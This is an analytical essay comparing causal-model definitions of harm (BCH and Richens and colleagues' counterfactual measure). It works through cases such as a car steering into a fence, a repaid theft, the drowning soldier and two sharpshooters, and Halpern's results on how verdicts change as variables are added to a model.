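Now let $P$ also take the value 2, for pulling Betty out without breaking her arm, and give the outcome variable a third value to match. Suppose that drowning has utility 0, survival with a broken arm 0.9 and survival without injury 1. A better alternative now exists, so H2 and H3 both hold, and the verdict depends on H1. If the default is survival without injury, 0.9 falls short of it and Veronica strictly harmed Betty. If the default is drowning, or any utility up to 0.9, there was no harm. Beckers and colleagues find the low default quite defensible, since someone in Betty's position would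 presumably care only about getting out alive.

So someone who denies that Veronica harmed Betty can say either that no gentler rescue was possible or that Betty had no claim to one. A witness could contradict the first defence, which is about the physical facts of the rescue, but couldn't settle the second, which is about what a drowning person is entitled to expect from a rescuer.

Shiffrin probably doesn't find harm here for the reason Beckers and colleagues give, which is that Veronica could have pulled Betty out without the fracture. Michael Rabenberg's *Harm* describes her account as non-comparative. On that account, a harm is a condition sufficiently at odds with a person's will, regardless of how things might have gone otherwise. A broken arm could meet that description even if every possible rescue would have broken it. The Pomona College course notes *Wrongful life lawsuits* draw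 on her article for a similar case, in which someone breaks your arm while pulling you out of a burning car. They describe this as harming you to prevent a greater harm, and they don't mention a gentler way to rescue you.

The remark about a gentler rescue fits better with Klocksiem's *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012), which Beckers and colleagues also quote. He discusses the objection that the comparative account makes it hard to see how we could harm someone in the course of benefiting them. A defender of that account needs a better alternative to compare the rescue with, as does anyone who uses the BCH definition.

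### Why an extra option can only add harm

In both examples, adding an option moved the verdict towards harm. Under BCH, this always happens for a single event as long as the utilities and the default stay the same and the new option doesn't change the outcomes of the old ones.

The reason is the form of the definition. H1 concerns only the actual outcome, which an untaken option can't affect. H2 requires that *some* alternative, with some set of variables held fixed, leads to a better outcome. If one of the old alternatives already did that, it still does after we lengthen the list. If none did, the new one might. The same reasoning covers H3, which applies to whichever alternative we are considering. A longer list can therefore turn no harm into harm, or harm into strict harm, but never the reverse. (Two events judged together are a partial exception. A new value can make one of them a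 cause by itself, and AC3 then rules out the pair. The harm doesn't disappear, but it now belongs to one event instead of both.)

The default limits how much adding options can change the verdict. Batman could always have given Robin something better than golf clubs, but if Robin is not below his default, Batman's stinginess isn't harmful, whichever gifts the model includes. Under the numerical version, the harm can't exceed the gap between the default and the actual outcome. For Bob that gap is 0.5, whichever manoeuvres we add.

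Once someone is below the default, though, only the range excludes fanciful alternatives. If a modeller adds "cure the disease permanently" to the options of the surgeon who can offer only a temporary cure, a successful operation becomes a strict harm. Adding that option would be absurd, but nothing in H1 to H3 forbids it.

The RBT definition behaves differently. Its formula uses the action that the agent took and one default action, and no others. Suppose the default for Bob's car is to do nothing. The harm is then $\max\{0,\, 0 - 0.5\} = 0$, and it stays at 0 when we add the alert, because the calculation never uses it. If we make the alert the default and accept what Bob says about his driving, the harm is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. A longer range gives the modeller more defaults to choose from, and has no other effect. (The path-specific version can find harm without the third option. If we keep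 doing nothing as the default and leave out the arrow from $\mathit{FH}$ to $\mathit{CH}$, the harm is again 0.5.)

An appendix to *Counterfactual Harm* shows how to recover strict harm under BCH from RBT harm when there is one action and one outcome. We calculate the RBT harm for every possible default action, take the largest result, and require that the person be below the default utility. Adding options can't lower the largest result, which also explains why extra options can increase harm but not reduce it.

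Both teams apply their definitions to a medical example in which the available options make a large difference. Half of all patients with a certain disease die if nobody treats them. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, so 20% die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. If the only options are Treatment 1 and no treatment, Treatment 1 harms nobody, because everyone who dies after taking it would have died anyway. Beckers and colleagues calculate that Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients if Treatment 2 is also an option. They assume the two treatments' effects are independent, so Treatment 2 would have saved 80% of the 20% who die. With no treatment as the default, the RBT figure for Treatment 1 is zero in both cases.

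Richens and colleagues object that medicine doesn't use the word this way. If another drug would have suited some patients better, doctors call the first one less effective for them, not harmful. Beckers and colleagues reply that with no treatment as the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Both points seem right. A further problem with the 16% is that it counts patients whom the other drug would have saved, but a doctor who can't identify those patients in advance can't act on that. Richens and colleagues concede that comparison with the best action might suit a doctor who could identify them.

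### Was the option really available?

Beckers and colleagues aim to state precisely where Bob and the manufacturer disagree, which is over whether $F$ has two values or three. They don't try to decide who is right. In Betty's case, they likewise say that reasonable people might disagree about whether a rescue without a fracture was possible. They don't expect there to be a unique correct model, but they think anyone who applies the definition needs guidelines on what counts as a reasonable range.

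This is a fair answer, but we can say more in Bob's case. Halpern and Hitchcock regard the choice of variables and values as partly subjective. Once the modeller has made that choice, though, the world determines which equations are correct, and in principle we can check them. So a modeller who doubts Bob's story can keep the alert on the list of options and argue about what would have followed from it, as in the last two rows of the table. The disagreement is then mostly about Bob's driving rather than about modelling.

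There are also cases where the modeller has to include the extra value. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a homeowner whose front door is stuck and opens only with a solid push. Two values, a solid push or none, are enough to model the door. But if any push would set off a burglar alarm, the variable needs a third value for a normal push, or no equation can describe the alarm correctly. Similarly, suppose $F = 0$ means only that the car doesn't steer into the fence. If Bob is right, $F = 0$ covers both ignoring him, which leads to a crash, and alerting him, which doesn't. No equation could then give a single outcome for $F = 0$, so the two-valued model would be faulty by anyone's standards.

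Evidence for Bob would have to show that he would have taken control and completed the swerve within 8 seconds. The 10-second figure is little help because it is an assumption about drivers in general, not a measure of how quickly he would have reacted. The car's sensors may have recorded whether the oncoming lane was clear. Bob's reactions are harder to establish because the alert never sounded, but one could put similar drivers in a simulator and count how many get past the obstacle.

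Suppose a fraction $q$ of them do, and the rest crash into the stationary car. Then the expected utility of alerting Bob was $q$, against 0.5 for the fence, so the fence was the better choice whenever $q$ was below one half. But the probability that the car strictly harmed him is still $q$, and the RBT harm with the alert as the default is $0.5q$. If $q$ is 0.3, the fence was the better choice given the odds, but there is a 30% chance that the other available option, alerting Bob, would have turned out better and that the car therefore strictly harmed him.

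A simulator also can't show whether the car was able to alert Bob. In the story, the manufacturer has restricted the system to two actions in such emergencies, so its software will never sound the alert. A causal model has no natural way to represent this restriction. When we set $F$ to 2, we replace the equation for the car's choice, so we can calculate the outcome whether or not the car could have made that choice. A modeller who wants to exclude actions the agent couldn't take has to build that restriction into either the variable's range or the other equations.

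Sometimes it is easy to tell which options are possible. In *Quantifying Harm*, Alice owes a waiter a tip on a $100 bill. The customary amount, and the default, is $20, but she has only $5 in her wallet, the restaurant takes tips only in cash, and there is no cash machine nearby. Beckers and colleagues conclude that she doesn't harm the waiter by leaving $5, because that is the most she can give. If she had $30, the same $5 would harm him. The cash in her wallet determines which tips are possible, but only if we think her choice began at the restaurant, since an hour earlier she could have stopped for cash on the way to dinner.

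In another of their examples, a hospital makes an argument like the manufacturer's. An AI system that is more accurate overall than human doctors overlooks an operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family and the hospital agree that the patient would probably have lived if a human had made the diagnosis. But the hospital says that using the system is the best policy, and that one should compare the death only with outcomes possible under that policy. Beckers and colleagues model this as a disagreement about the default utility. It is more naturally a disagreement about the range, since the hospital wants to exclude the human diagnosis as an alternative.

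Alastair Norcross would have expected trouble here, since he holds that we can only say that an act was worse for someone than one alternative and better than another. Bob and the manufacturer could agree that steering into the fence was better for Bob than doing nothing and, if Bob is right about his driving, worse for him than alerting him. Eggleston, in *Some Acts Really Harm*, criticises Norcross's view and defends plain statements that an act harmed someone. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* also allows such statements, but holds that a situation raises particular questions about a person's good, and that only some acts are relevant alternatives for answering them. On that view, we would first have to decide whether we are asking about the car or about the people who built it.

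That distinction matters because, if the range simply copied the software's options, a manufacturer could reduce the strict harm its cars do by deleting options, while the injuries stayed the same. To avoid this, a modeller can add a variable for whether the manufacturer installed the emergency alert, and write the equations so that choosing to alert Bob has no effect without it. If Bob is right about his driving, the car's steering into the fence then harmed him but did not strictly harm him, while the manufacturer's decision to leave out the alert strictly harmed him.

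## The stolen money that is paid back: how the outcome is described

Nobody disputes that Batman is dead or that the fence injured Bob, so the outcome was easy to describe in those cases. In other cases, the modeller may have to decide when to measure how well off someone is, which effects to count, and whether to record them in one variable or several, and each choice can change the verdict.

### A theft that someone repays

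Richens and colleagues give a counterexample to BCH in which stolen money is paid back. Bob has one dollar. Alice hacks into his credit card and steals $K$ dollars from him. Eve sees this, takes pity on him and gives him $K$ dollars. Richens and colleagues think Alice harmed Bob and Eve benefited him, and that Eve's gift shouldn't cancel the harm.

Let $A$ be the amount Alice takes, $E$ the amount Eve gives and $Y$ Bob's final wealth in dollars:

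$$E = A, \qquad Y = 1 - A + E$$

Suppose Bob's utility is his final wealth and the default is the one dollar he started with. Since $A$ and $E$ both equal $K$, he ends up with one dollar. That is no worse than the default, so Alice did not harm him, however much she stole.

H1 is the only condition that fails. If we hold Eve's payment at $K$ and set Alice's theft to 0, Bob has $1 + K$ dollars, so the theft is an actual cause of his having less than that. One could therefore try to get a verdict of harm by raising the default. In the numerical version of BCH, the harm is

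$$\max\{0,\; \min(d,\, 1 + K) - 1\}$$

and it equals $K$ only if the default $d$ is at least $1 + K$. If Alice stole 500 dollars, Bob's default would have to be at least 501 dollars, and if she stole 5,000, at least 5,001. Richens and colleagues object that Bob has no reason to expect more money than he started with, and that the default shouldn't depend on what Alice chose to steal. A high default also has a bad side effect. Suppose it is 501 dollars, Alice steals nothing and Eve therefore gives nothing. Bob's one dollar is now far below the default, and a gift of 500 dollars would have brought him up to it. Eve then strictly harms him by not giving him 500 dollars for no reason.

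Richens and colleagues use path-specific harm instead. The default action is that Alice steals nothing, and they leave out the arrow from the theft to Eve's payment. The payment stays at $K$, so Bob would have had $1 + K$ dollars, and the harm is $K$. The total harm is zero, because without the theft Eve would have given him nothing. This path-specific comparison is odd, since Eve repays a theft that never happened, but it gives the amount Alice took. They want that amount because we might wish to punish Alice in proportion to the harm she did, and reward Eve in the same way.

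*Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) applies a similar idea to whole populations. It splits harm into a direct part and an indirect part that runs through an intermediate variable, such as Eve's response here, and estimates bounds on each. The paper presents path-specific harm as a new subject, although Richens and colleagues had defined it in an appendix four years earlier.

BCH also gives a harm of $K$ if we measure Bob's wealth before Eve repays him, and this requires neither a choice of paths nor an inflated default. The outcome is then $1 - A$. Its actual value is $1 - K$, below the default of 1, and without the theft it would have been 1. H1, H2 and H3 all hold, so Alice strictly harmed Bob, and the amount of harm is $1 - (1 - K) = K$.

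A case from Rabenberg supports the earlier measurement. Someone breaks your arm while you are unconscious and then restores it to its original state. Rabenberg says the first act harms you and the second benefits you. A model whose only outcome is the final condition of your arm would show neither the harm nor the benefit.

Measuring Bob's wealth before Eve's gift can't show that the gift benefits him, because the gift doesn't affect what he had earlier. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues define benefit as the mirror image of harm, so an act benefits someone only if it leaves them above a default. If the default is one dollar, Eve's gift doesn't benefit Bob, because it only brings him back to one dollar. To count it as a benefit, we need a second model in which the outcome is his final wealth and the default is the $1 - K$ dollars that Alice left him with.

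We could also put Bob's wealth at both times into one outcome. The theft then harms him if being without the money for a while is worse for him than having it throughout. How much it harms him depends on what happened in between. If Eve repaid him within a minute and he never noticed, the harm may be close to zero, but if he missed a rent payment, it could be large. This is probably the best description if we want to know how the theft affected Bob's life. It is less useful for Richens and colleagues' purpose, because the harm Alice did would then depend on how quickly Eve repaid him.

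### The robbed golfer

In the plain golf-clubs case, Batman only fails to benefit Robin by keeping his clubs. Richens and colleagues add a robber, Eve, who plans to rob Robin but wouldn't dare if he were holding a golf club. Batman doesn't know about her plan and has no obligation to give Robin anything. He keeps the clubs, and Eve robs Robin.

Let $G$ be 1 if Batman gives Robin the clubs, and $R$ be 1 if Eve robs him, so that

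$$R = \lnot G$$

If the outcome records only whether Robin has clubs, nothing has changed from the plain case, and H1 fails.

Suppose the outcome now records both the clubs and the robbery. Robin's utility is 0 if he has no clubs and loses his money to Eve, 0.5 if he has no clubs but keeps his money, and 1 if he has both. His actual utility of 0 is below the natural default of 0.5, so H1 holds. If Batman had given him the clubs, Eve would not have robbed him and his utility would have been 1, so H2 and H3 also hold. Batman strictly harmed Robin, and we don't need to hold anything fixed to show it.

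Under RBT, the verdict is no harm whichever outcome we use, because Batman kept his clubs, which is the default action.

Richens and colleagues think that BCH gets this case wrong and that no default utility can fix it. Eve clearly harmed Robin, so the default must be above 0, but any default above 0 means that Batman harmed him too.

Beckers and colleagues accept the verdict. They reply that causing Robin to have no clubs is different from causing someone to rob him, and that the default of 0.5 captures the difference, since Robin falls below it only in the second case. The numerical version supports them here, because the default caps Batman's harm at $0.5 - 0 = 0.5$, the loss from the robbery alone, and the clubs Robin didn't get add nothing. But Eve's harm is also 0.5, because Robin would have had 0.5 if she had left him alone, so Batman, who kept his own clubs, gets the same score as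 Eve, who committed the robbery.

### Is harm a moral notion?

Beckers and colleagues don't see that as a problem, because their verdict on Batman doesn't imply that he did anything blameworthy. They think Richens and colleagues confuse harm with blame. They argue that forest fires harm people, and that saying so isn't a moral judgement about the fire. Either the same is true when we say that a person's action harmed someone, or we need one account of harm for natural events and another for actions.

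Beckers and colleagues trace the disagreement about Robin to the way Richens and colleagues choose a default action. In the plain case, Batman has no ethical obligation to give his clubs away, so the default is that he keeps them. His obligations are the same when Eve is waiting, so the default is the same, and their account can't reflect the difference the robbery makes. Richens and colleagues say that their formula extends easily to natural events. Beckers and colleagues agree about the formula, but point out that it is much less clear how to choose a default for natural events, which have no obligations.

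Philosophers of harm have their own reasons for distinguishing harm from wrongdoing. Rabenberg reports that Bradley wanted any account of harm to satisfy a condition he called amorality, meaning that it shouldn't presuppose that harming is wrong. Rabenberg accepts this condition and applies it to a billionaire who loses a thousand dollars. Rabenberg thinks the loss is a harm whether or not a thief took the money, and that theft adds a wrong but no further harm.

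This makes the reply fairly convincing for Batman. His ignorance of Eve affects whether we should blame him, but not what happened to Robin because Batman kept the clubs. But anyone deciding who should compensate Robin needs to distinguish Batman from Eve, and the harm scores can't do that. Beckers and colleagues themselves call for a full theory of moral responsibility that combines harm and blame.

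The reply is much weaker for the stolen money. Beckers and colleagues say that calling a repaid theft harmful makes sense only if harm is a moral notion. But if a computer error at the bank, rather than Alice, took $K$ dollars from Bob's account and Eve made up the loss, the equations would be the same and there would be no thief to blame. We could still ask whether the error harmed Bob before Eve helped him, and the answer would depend on when we measured his wealth.

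BCH also relies partly on moral judgements. Its default in the plain case depends on Robin's having no claim to the clubs, and what people can claim is at least partly a moral question. Both definitions therefore use moral judgements to set the baseline, but they differ over whether these concern what the agent should do or what the other person can expect.

### Two children

The third example comes from Beckers and colleagues, who use it to show how their definition departs from the counterfactual comparative account. A parent has two children and must choose which of them will live. $X$ is 1 if the parent chooses the first child and 2 if the parent chooses the second. $L_1$ and $L_2$ are 1 if the first and second child respectively live:

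$$L_1 = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } X = 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } X = 2 \end{cases} \qquad L_2 = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } X = 1 \\ 1 & \text{if } X = 2 \end{cases} \qquad O = (L_1, L_2)$$

The question is whether the choice harms the parent. Let the parent's utility be 1 if both children live, 0.5 if only one does and 0 if neither does, and let the default utility be 1. The parent chooses the first child, so $O = (1, 0)$ and the utility is 0.5.

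H1 holds because 0.5 is below 1. For H2, we hold $L_1$ at its actual value of 1 and set $X$ to 2. The second child lives because of the new choice, and the first lives because we hold that fact fixed. The outcome is $(1, 1)$, with a utility of 1. If we hold nothing fixed, switching the choice gives $(0, 1)$, which has a utility of 0.5, the same as the actual outcome. H3 therefore holds too, and the choice strictly harmed the parent. By symmetry, choosing the second child would also have strictly harmed the parent.

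Now remove $L_1$ and $L_2$ and let the choice determine the combined outcome directly:

$$O = \begin{cases} (1, 0) & \text{if } X = 1 \\ (0, 1) & \text{if } X = 2 \end{cases}$$

$O$ can still take the value $(1, 1)$, but neither choice produces it, and there is no other variable to hold fixed. Switching the choice changes which child lives and leaves the parent's utility at 0.5. H2 therefore fails, and the choice did not harm the parent. The counterfactual comparative account gives the same answer. (In both models the choice strictly harms the child who dies, if we use that child's utility instead.)

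RBT harm changes in the same way. With the other choice as the default action, the total harm to the parent is zero in both models. The path-specific harm is 0.5 in the first model if we leave out the arrow from $X$ to $L_1$. The second model has only one arrow, and the path-specific harm is zero whether or not we keep it.

### Packaging the outcome

Beckers and colleagues have a rule that seems to decide between these two models. An action often affects many things that together make up the outcome, and they deliberately put all of them into the single variable $O$. They allow interventions only on the complete outcome, because they don't want to consider how one part of it affects another. In the robbed golfer's case, Robin's having clubs would prevent the robbery, and both are part of the outcome, so under the rule we can't hold the robbery fixed while we change who has the clubs.

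Richens and colleagues say they are unsure how far this rule extends. They argue that if it means BCH can't handle actions with several effects, it is a strong limitation and would make contingencies unnecessary. They find this reading unlikely, because Beckers and colleagues use several variables and a contingency in cases like the heart attack, and therefore assume that BCH allows every contingency.

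Part of this worry comes from two different uses of the word "outcome". Richens and colleagues use it for everything the agent's action can influence, while Beckers and colleagues use it only for what determines the person's utility. Whether the cannonball kills Batman depends on the heart attack, but his utility depends only on whether he is dead. We can therefore leave the variable for the cannonball killing him out of the outcome and hold it fixed. We can leave out Eve's repayment for the same reason if Bob's utility depends only on his final wealth.

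The two children are a harder case for the rule. The parent's utility depends only on which children live, so $L_1$ is part of the outcome by any ordinary reading. Yet Beckers and colleagues hold it fixed, and their verdict of strict harm depends on doing so. If they applied their own rule, they would have to use the second model and conclude that the choice did not harm the parent. They could reply that $L_1$ and $L_2$ are separate events that cause $O$, but a modeller could say the same about the parts of any outcome, and the rule would then exclude nothing.

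Later work by two of the three suggests why that reply is doubtful. In *Causal Models with Constraints*, Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023) point out that total cholesterol isn't causally related to the kinds of cholesterol that make it up. Yet a standard causal model lets us set the total and its parts independently, even to levels that don't add up, so they add constraints that exclude impossible combinations. The first child's survival is likewise a part of the combined outcome, not a cause of it. But such a constraint wouldn't change the verdict, because holding $L_1$ at 1 and switching the choice gives a consistent combination in which both children live. That outcome is unavailable only because someone has forced the parent to choose.

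We can add the person who forces the choice to the model. Let $F$ be 1 if someone forces the choice and 0 otherwise, and let both children live if $F$ is 0. If one variable represents the survival of both children, forcing the choice strictly harms the parent, because the utility would otherwise have been 1, but the parent's own choice does not. If $L_1$ and $L_2$ are separate variables, forcing the choice and the parent's own choice both strictly harm the parent.

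## The drowning soldier and the two sharpshooters: can a verdict keep changing as variables are added?

The parent's choice counted as harmful because, in that model, we could hold the first child's survival fixed while changing the choice. In an appendix to *Counterfactual Harm*, Richens and colleagues argue that this freedom to hold things fixed leads BCH to find harm where there is none.

In this example, a soldier has fallen into a river and is drowning. His officer is on the bank and has a responsibility to help him if he can. Two enemy sharpshooters are watching. The first will shoot the soldier if the officer tries to rescue him, and the second will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter shoots the soldier dead. The soldier would have died whatever the officer did, so it seems wrong to say the officer's decision harmed him.

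Let $R$ be 1 if the officer attempts a rescue, $S_1$ and $S_2$ be 1 if the first and second sharpshooter respectively shoot, and $D$ be 1 if the soldier dies. The equations are:

$$S_1 = R, \qquad S_2 = \lnot R, \qquad D = \lnot(R \land \lnot S_1 \land \lnot S_2)$$

The last equation means the soldier lives only if the officer tries to rescue him and neither sharpshooter shoots. In the story, $R = 0$, $S_1 = 0$, $S_2 = 1$ and $D = 1$. Let the soldier's utility be 1 if he lives and 0 if he dies, and let the default utility be above 0.

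To apply BCH, we hold $S_1$ at its actual value of 0 and set $R$ to 1. The second sharpshooter doesn't shoot because the officer is attempting a rescue, and the first doesn't because we hold $S_1$ at 0. The soldier lives, so H2 holds. If we set $R$ to 1 but hold nothing fixed, the first sharpshooter shoots the soldier, which is no better than what happened, so H3 also holds and the officer strictly harmed the soldier.

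This contingency is possible, since the first rifle could have jammed. Halpern notes that adding a variable to a model commits the modeller to being able to intervene on it, and here the intervention is easy to imagine. But it is hard to see why a jam that didn't happen should count against the officer. Richens and colleagues conclude that causing a bad outcome is necessary for harm but not sufficient. Their own measure gives a harm of zero, because the soldier would also have died if the officer had attempted a rescue. Leaving out the arrow from $R$ to $S_1$ would give a harm of 1, but they don't think the resulting model answers the question we are asking about the officer.

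This case has the same equations as the greenhouse once we recode one variable and drop another. Let $L = \lnot R$, so that $L$ is 1 if the officer leaves the soldier in the river. Then $S_1 = 1 - L$. Since $S_2$ always equals $L$, we can drop it, which gives $D = \max(L, S_1)$. The officer takes Mara's place, and the first sharpshooter takes the timer's. If the utilities and the default are also the same, then under BCH the officer harmed the soldier if Mara harmed Tom. People who judge the two cases differently may be thinking that Mara interfered with seedlings that were doing well, while the officer left alone a man who was already drowning. A modeller who wants the verdicts to differ has to represent that difference in the default or the choice of variables.

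### The man who fired

If the soldier's default is death, H1 fails, and under BCH the officer did not harm him. Beckers and colleagues found such a low default defensible for Betty, who was also drowning. Richens and colleagues rule it out for the soldier because, they argue, the second sharpshooter clearly harmed him, and BCH can give that verdict only if the default is above 0. Beckers and colleagues let the default vary with the context but not with the event we are judging, so the same default must apply to both the officer and the sharpshooter.

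However, in the model that Richens and colleagues give, BCH doesn't find that the second sharpshooter harmed the soldier, no matter how high the default is. Setting $S_2$ to 0 leaves the officer on the bank, and the equation for $D$ makes an unrescued soldier die whether or not anyone shoots him. Holding $S_1$ fixed doesn't change this, so the shot is not an actual cause of the death. It isn't part of a joint cause either, because the officer's decision is a cause by itself and AC3 rules out adding anything to it. BCH does find that the officer harmed the soldier in this model.

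The RBT measure has the same problem. If the default is not to shoot, the soldier drowns under the default, so the sharpshooter's total harm is zero. Path-specific harm is also zero, since the only arrow from $S_2$ goes directly to $D$.

The model doesn't distinguish death by shooting from death by drowning, and we can repair it in the same way as the cannonball model. Let $\mathit{KB}$ be 1 if a bullet kills the soldier and $\mathit{KW}$ be 1 if the water does:

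$$\mathit{KB} = S_1 \lor S_2, \qquad \mathit{KW} = \lnot R \land \lnot \mathit{KB}, \qquad D = \mathit{KB} \lor \mathit{KW}$$

In the story, $\mathit{KB} = 1$ and $\mathit{KW} = 0$. If we hold $\mathit{KW}$ at 0 and set $S_2$ to 0, nobody shoots the soldier, he doesn't drown, and he lives. The second sharpshooter therefore strictly harmed him. Path-specific harm is now 1 if we leave out the arrow from $\mathit{KB}$ to $\mathit{KW}$.

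Even with the repair, the verdict is still that the officer strictly harmed the soldier, because if we hold $S_1$ at 0 and set $R$ to 1, both $\mathit{KB}$ and $\mathit{KW}$ are 0 and the soldier lives. The numerical version of BCH gives the officer and the sharpshooter the same score, the full gap between the default and death. The repair even strengthens the counterexample, because the argument for a default above 0 now works.

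### Leaving out the idle rifle

The verdict on the officer depends entirely on the first sharpshooter, who did nothing. Suppose we remove $S_1$ from the original model and fold it into the equation for $D$. Since $S_1$ always equals $R$, we get

$$D = \lnot(R \land \lnot R \land \lnot S_2) = 1$$

The soldier now dies whatever anyone does, so nobody harmed him. If we remove $S_1$ from the repaired model instead, the equation for the bullet becomes $\mathit{KB} = R \lor S_2$. The second sharpshooter still harmed the soldier, by the same argument as before. The officer didn't, because a rescue attempt now leads directly to a fatal bullet, and the model no longer has a variable that we could hold fixed at its actual value to prevent this.

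| Variables in the model | Did the officer harm the soldier? | Did the second sharpshooter? |
|---|---|---|
| $R, S_2, D$ | No | No |
| $R, S_1, S_2, D$ | Yes, strictly | No |
| $R, S_2, \mathit{KB}, \mathit{KW}, D$ | No | Yes, strictly |
| $R, S_1, S_2, \mathit{KB}, \mathit{KW}, D$ | Yes, strictly | Yes, strictly |

All four combinations of verdicts occur, although the models agree about every relation among the variables they share. The model in the third row matches most people's judgement, but it leaves out the first sharpshooter, whom the story mentions. Halpern thinks it is fairly clear that a model needs variables for events the story explicitly mentions. By that standard, $S_1$ belongs in the model. The officer's defender could reply that the first sharpshooter is part of the background, like the current in the river. That may be reasonable unless we want to consider what would have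 happened if his rifle had jammed.

### Halpern's alternating models

Adding $S_1$ changed the verdict on the officer from no harm to harm. Could adding more variables change it back? Halpern studies the same question for verdicts of causation, considering only conservative extensions. A model $M'$ is a conservative extension of $M$ if it has the same exogenous variables, includes all of $M$'s endogenous variables, and meets one further condition. In every context, whenever we set all but one of $M$'s endogenous variables to the same values in both models, the remaining one must take the same value in $M'$ as in $M$.

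Halpern proves that the two models then agree about every statement that mentions only old variables, including statements about what would happen if we intervened on some of them and let the rest follow their equations. He compares adding variables in this way to looking at the same situation through a better magnifying glass. A model that also let Billy's rock shatter the bottle without hitting it would not qualify, because it would change what we already knew about the old variables.

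Halpern's results use the updated definition of actual cause from 2005, while BCH uses his later, modified one. The updated definition lets a contingency give other variables values they didn't actually have. To compensate, it also requires that, with the candidate cause in place, the effect still occurs under the contingency, even if we return any of the changed variables to their normal behaviour or reset any of the others to their actual values.

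He starts with two unrelated facts, $A = 1$ and $B = 1$. One of his other examples can supply a story. A bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee ($A = 1$), and the person survives ($B = 1$). An assassin had planned to poison the coffee but had a change of heart, so there was no poison in it. The sequence begins like this:

- **$M_0$** has only $A$ and $B$. In the actual context, the person survives with or without the antidote, so the antidote is not a cause of survival.
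- **$M_1$** adds $X_1$, which is 1 if the assassin refrains. The person dies only if $A$ and $X_1$ are both 0. If we suppose that the assassin did use the poison, survival depends on the antidote. The second requirement also holds, since someone who has the antidote survives either way. The antidote is therefore a cause.
- **$M_2$** adds $Y_1$, which copies $X_1$. The person now dies if $A$, $X_1$ and $Y_1$ are all 0, and also if $A$ is 1 but $X_1$ and $Y_1$ differ. To make survival depend on the antidote, we need $X_1$ and $Y_1$ to be 0. But if we then return just one of them to 1, they differ, and the person dies despite the antidote. The second requirement fails, and the antidote is no longer a cause.
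- **$M_3$** adds $X_2$, which works as $X_1$ did in $M_1$, like a second assassin. The antidote is a cause again, until $M_4$ adds $Y_2$.

Halpern proved that a verdict can keep changing forever as variables are added (Theorem 6.1). He constructs an infinite sequence of models, each a conservative extension of the one before, in which $A = 1$ is a cause of $B = 1$ in the odd-numbered models but not in the even-numbered ones. The construction works from any starting model in which the two events both happen and neither depends on the other. Strevens had already shown, for a different definition of causation, that a cause can stop being one when a modeller adds variables, but endless reversals are a much worse problem.

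A natural variable can have the same effect as the artificial $Y_1$. Halpern suggests a variable for whether the antidote neutralises any poison. Its actual value is 0 because there was no poison, and adding it stops the antidote from being a cause of survival under the updated definition. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) gives a doorbell example that uses the original 2001 definition. Adding a variable that is 1 when two others are both 1 removes one of the causes, even though the new model is logically equivalent to the old one.

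Halpern also proves that whenever the 2001 definition finds a cause that the 2005 revision rejects, adding variables in some conservative extension makes the 2001 definition reject it too. In the case of the prisoner whom C shot, a variable for A loading the gun and B firing it is enough. But other cases may need many extra variables, and some of them may not correspond to anything natural. In some applications, the modeller can't choose the variables. When researchers use causality to explain software errors, for example, the program's specification determines them.

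### Normality

Halpern finds endless alternation "somewhat disconcerting" but doubts that it matters in practice. A child may think that throwing a rock is enough to shatter a bottle, and later learn that the rock has to hit it. Such discoveries should change our causal judgements, but there are few of them. Most features we haven't noticed make a difference only in very unusual circumstances, because otherwise we would have noticed them already.

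To make this precise, he ranks situations by how normal they are, and allows a contingency only if the resulting situation is at least as normal as the actual one. He then assumes that any situation in which a new variable departs from its equation fails this test. His Corollary 6.4 states that under this assumption, a single event that isn't a cause in the original model isn't a cause in any conservative extension that keeps the old comparisons of normality. In $M_1$, for example, we had to suppose that the assassin used the poison, contrary to the equation for $X_1$ in that context. If that counts as less normal than what happened, the antidote never becomes a cause.

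Adding a variable can still turn a cause into a non-cause, as it did with Billy's throw under the updated definition. By Halpern's corollary, adding another variable cannot turn that non-cause back into a cause.

Two events judged together can behave differently from a single event. In one of Halpern's examples, two scanners record a vote. As variables are added, the pair of readings goes from not being a cause of the candidate's victory to being one, then back to not being one. Even for such pairs, the normality assumption rules out a change from cause to non-cause and back to cause.

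Halpern admits that his assumption is strong. It amounts to treating what happens in the actual context as normal for every added variable. He thinks this is often reasonable, since people tend to leave things out of a story when those things behave as expected.

### Under BCH, a verdict of harm stays

Beckers and colleagues write that most of what they say about harm would also apply to other definitions of actual causation, but stability is an exception. If we replaced the modified definition with the updated one and let $B = 1$ be a bad outcome, Halpern's sequence would alternate between harm and no harm forever. Under the modified definition, we can hold $X_1$ only at its actual value of 1, so the person survives without the antidote and the verdict is no harm in every model.

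More generally, a conservative extension can't reverse a verdict of harm under BCH if the event is a single variable and the ranges, utilities and default stay the same. This follows from Halpern's proof that the original model $M$ and its extension $M'$ agree about the old variables. Suppose that $X = x$ harms someone in $M$. Then there is an alternative $x'$ and a set $W$ of variables such that setting $X$ to $x'$ while holding $W$ at its actual values leads to a better outcome. In $M'$, the variables in $W$ have the same actual values and the same intervention leads to the same outcome, so H2 still holds. H1 still holds because neither the actual outcome nor the default has changed. AC3 also holds, because a single variable has no smaller part that could meet the other conditions alone.

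With nothing held fixed, $x'$ would also have led to the same outcome in $M'$ as in $M$, so strict harm in $M$ is still strict harm in $M'$. The numerical measure of harm can't fall either, because every contrast available in $M$ is still available in $M'$.

Adding variables can change a verdict from no harm to harm because it gives us more things to hold fixed, which is how adding $S_1$ made the officer's decision harmful. If the event has more than two possible values, the verdict can also change from harm to strict harm, since a new contingency may bring in an alternative that meets H3. Adding variables never reverses these changes. Adding options to an event's range also changed verdicts in only one direction.

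Joint causes are different, because AC3 can rule them out, as it did for the heart attack and the cannonball once the heart attack was a cause by itself. A joint cause ruled out this way stays ruled out because, by the same argument as before, the smaller cause remains a cause in every further extension. So a verdict on a pair of events can go from no to yes and back to no, but it can't change again.

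For single events, the three sets of rules compare as follows:

| Definition of actual cause | Can adding variables turn a non-cause into a cause? | Can it turn a cause into a non-cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Updated | Yes | Yes, and the answer can alternate forever |
| Updated, with Halpern's normality assumption | No | Yes |
| Modified, as in BCH | Yes | No |

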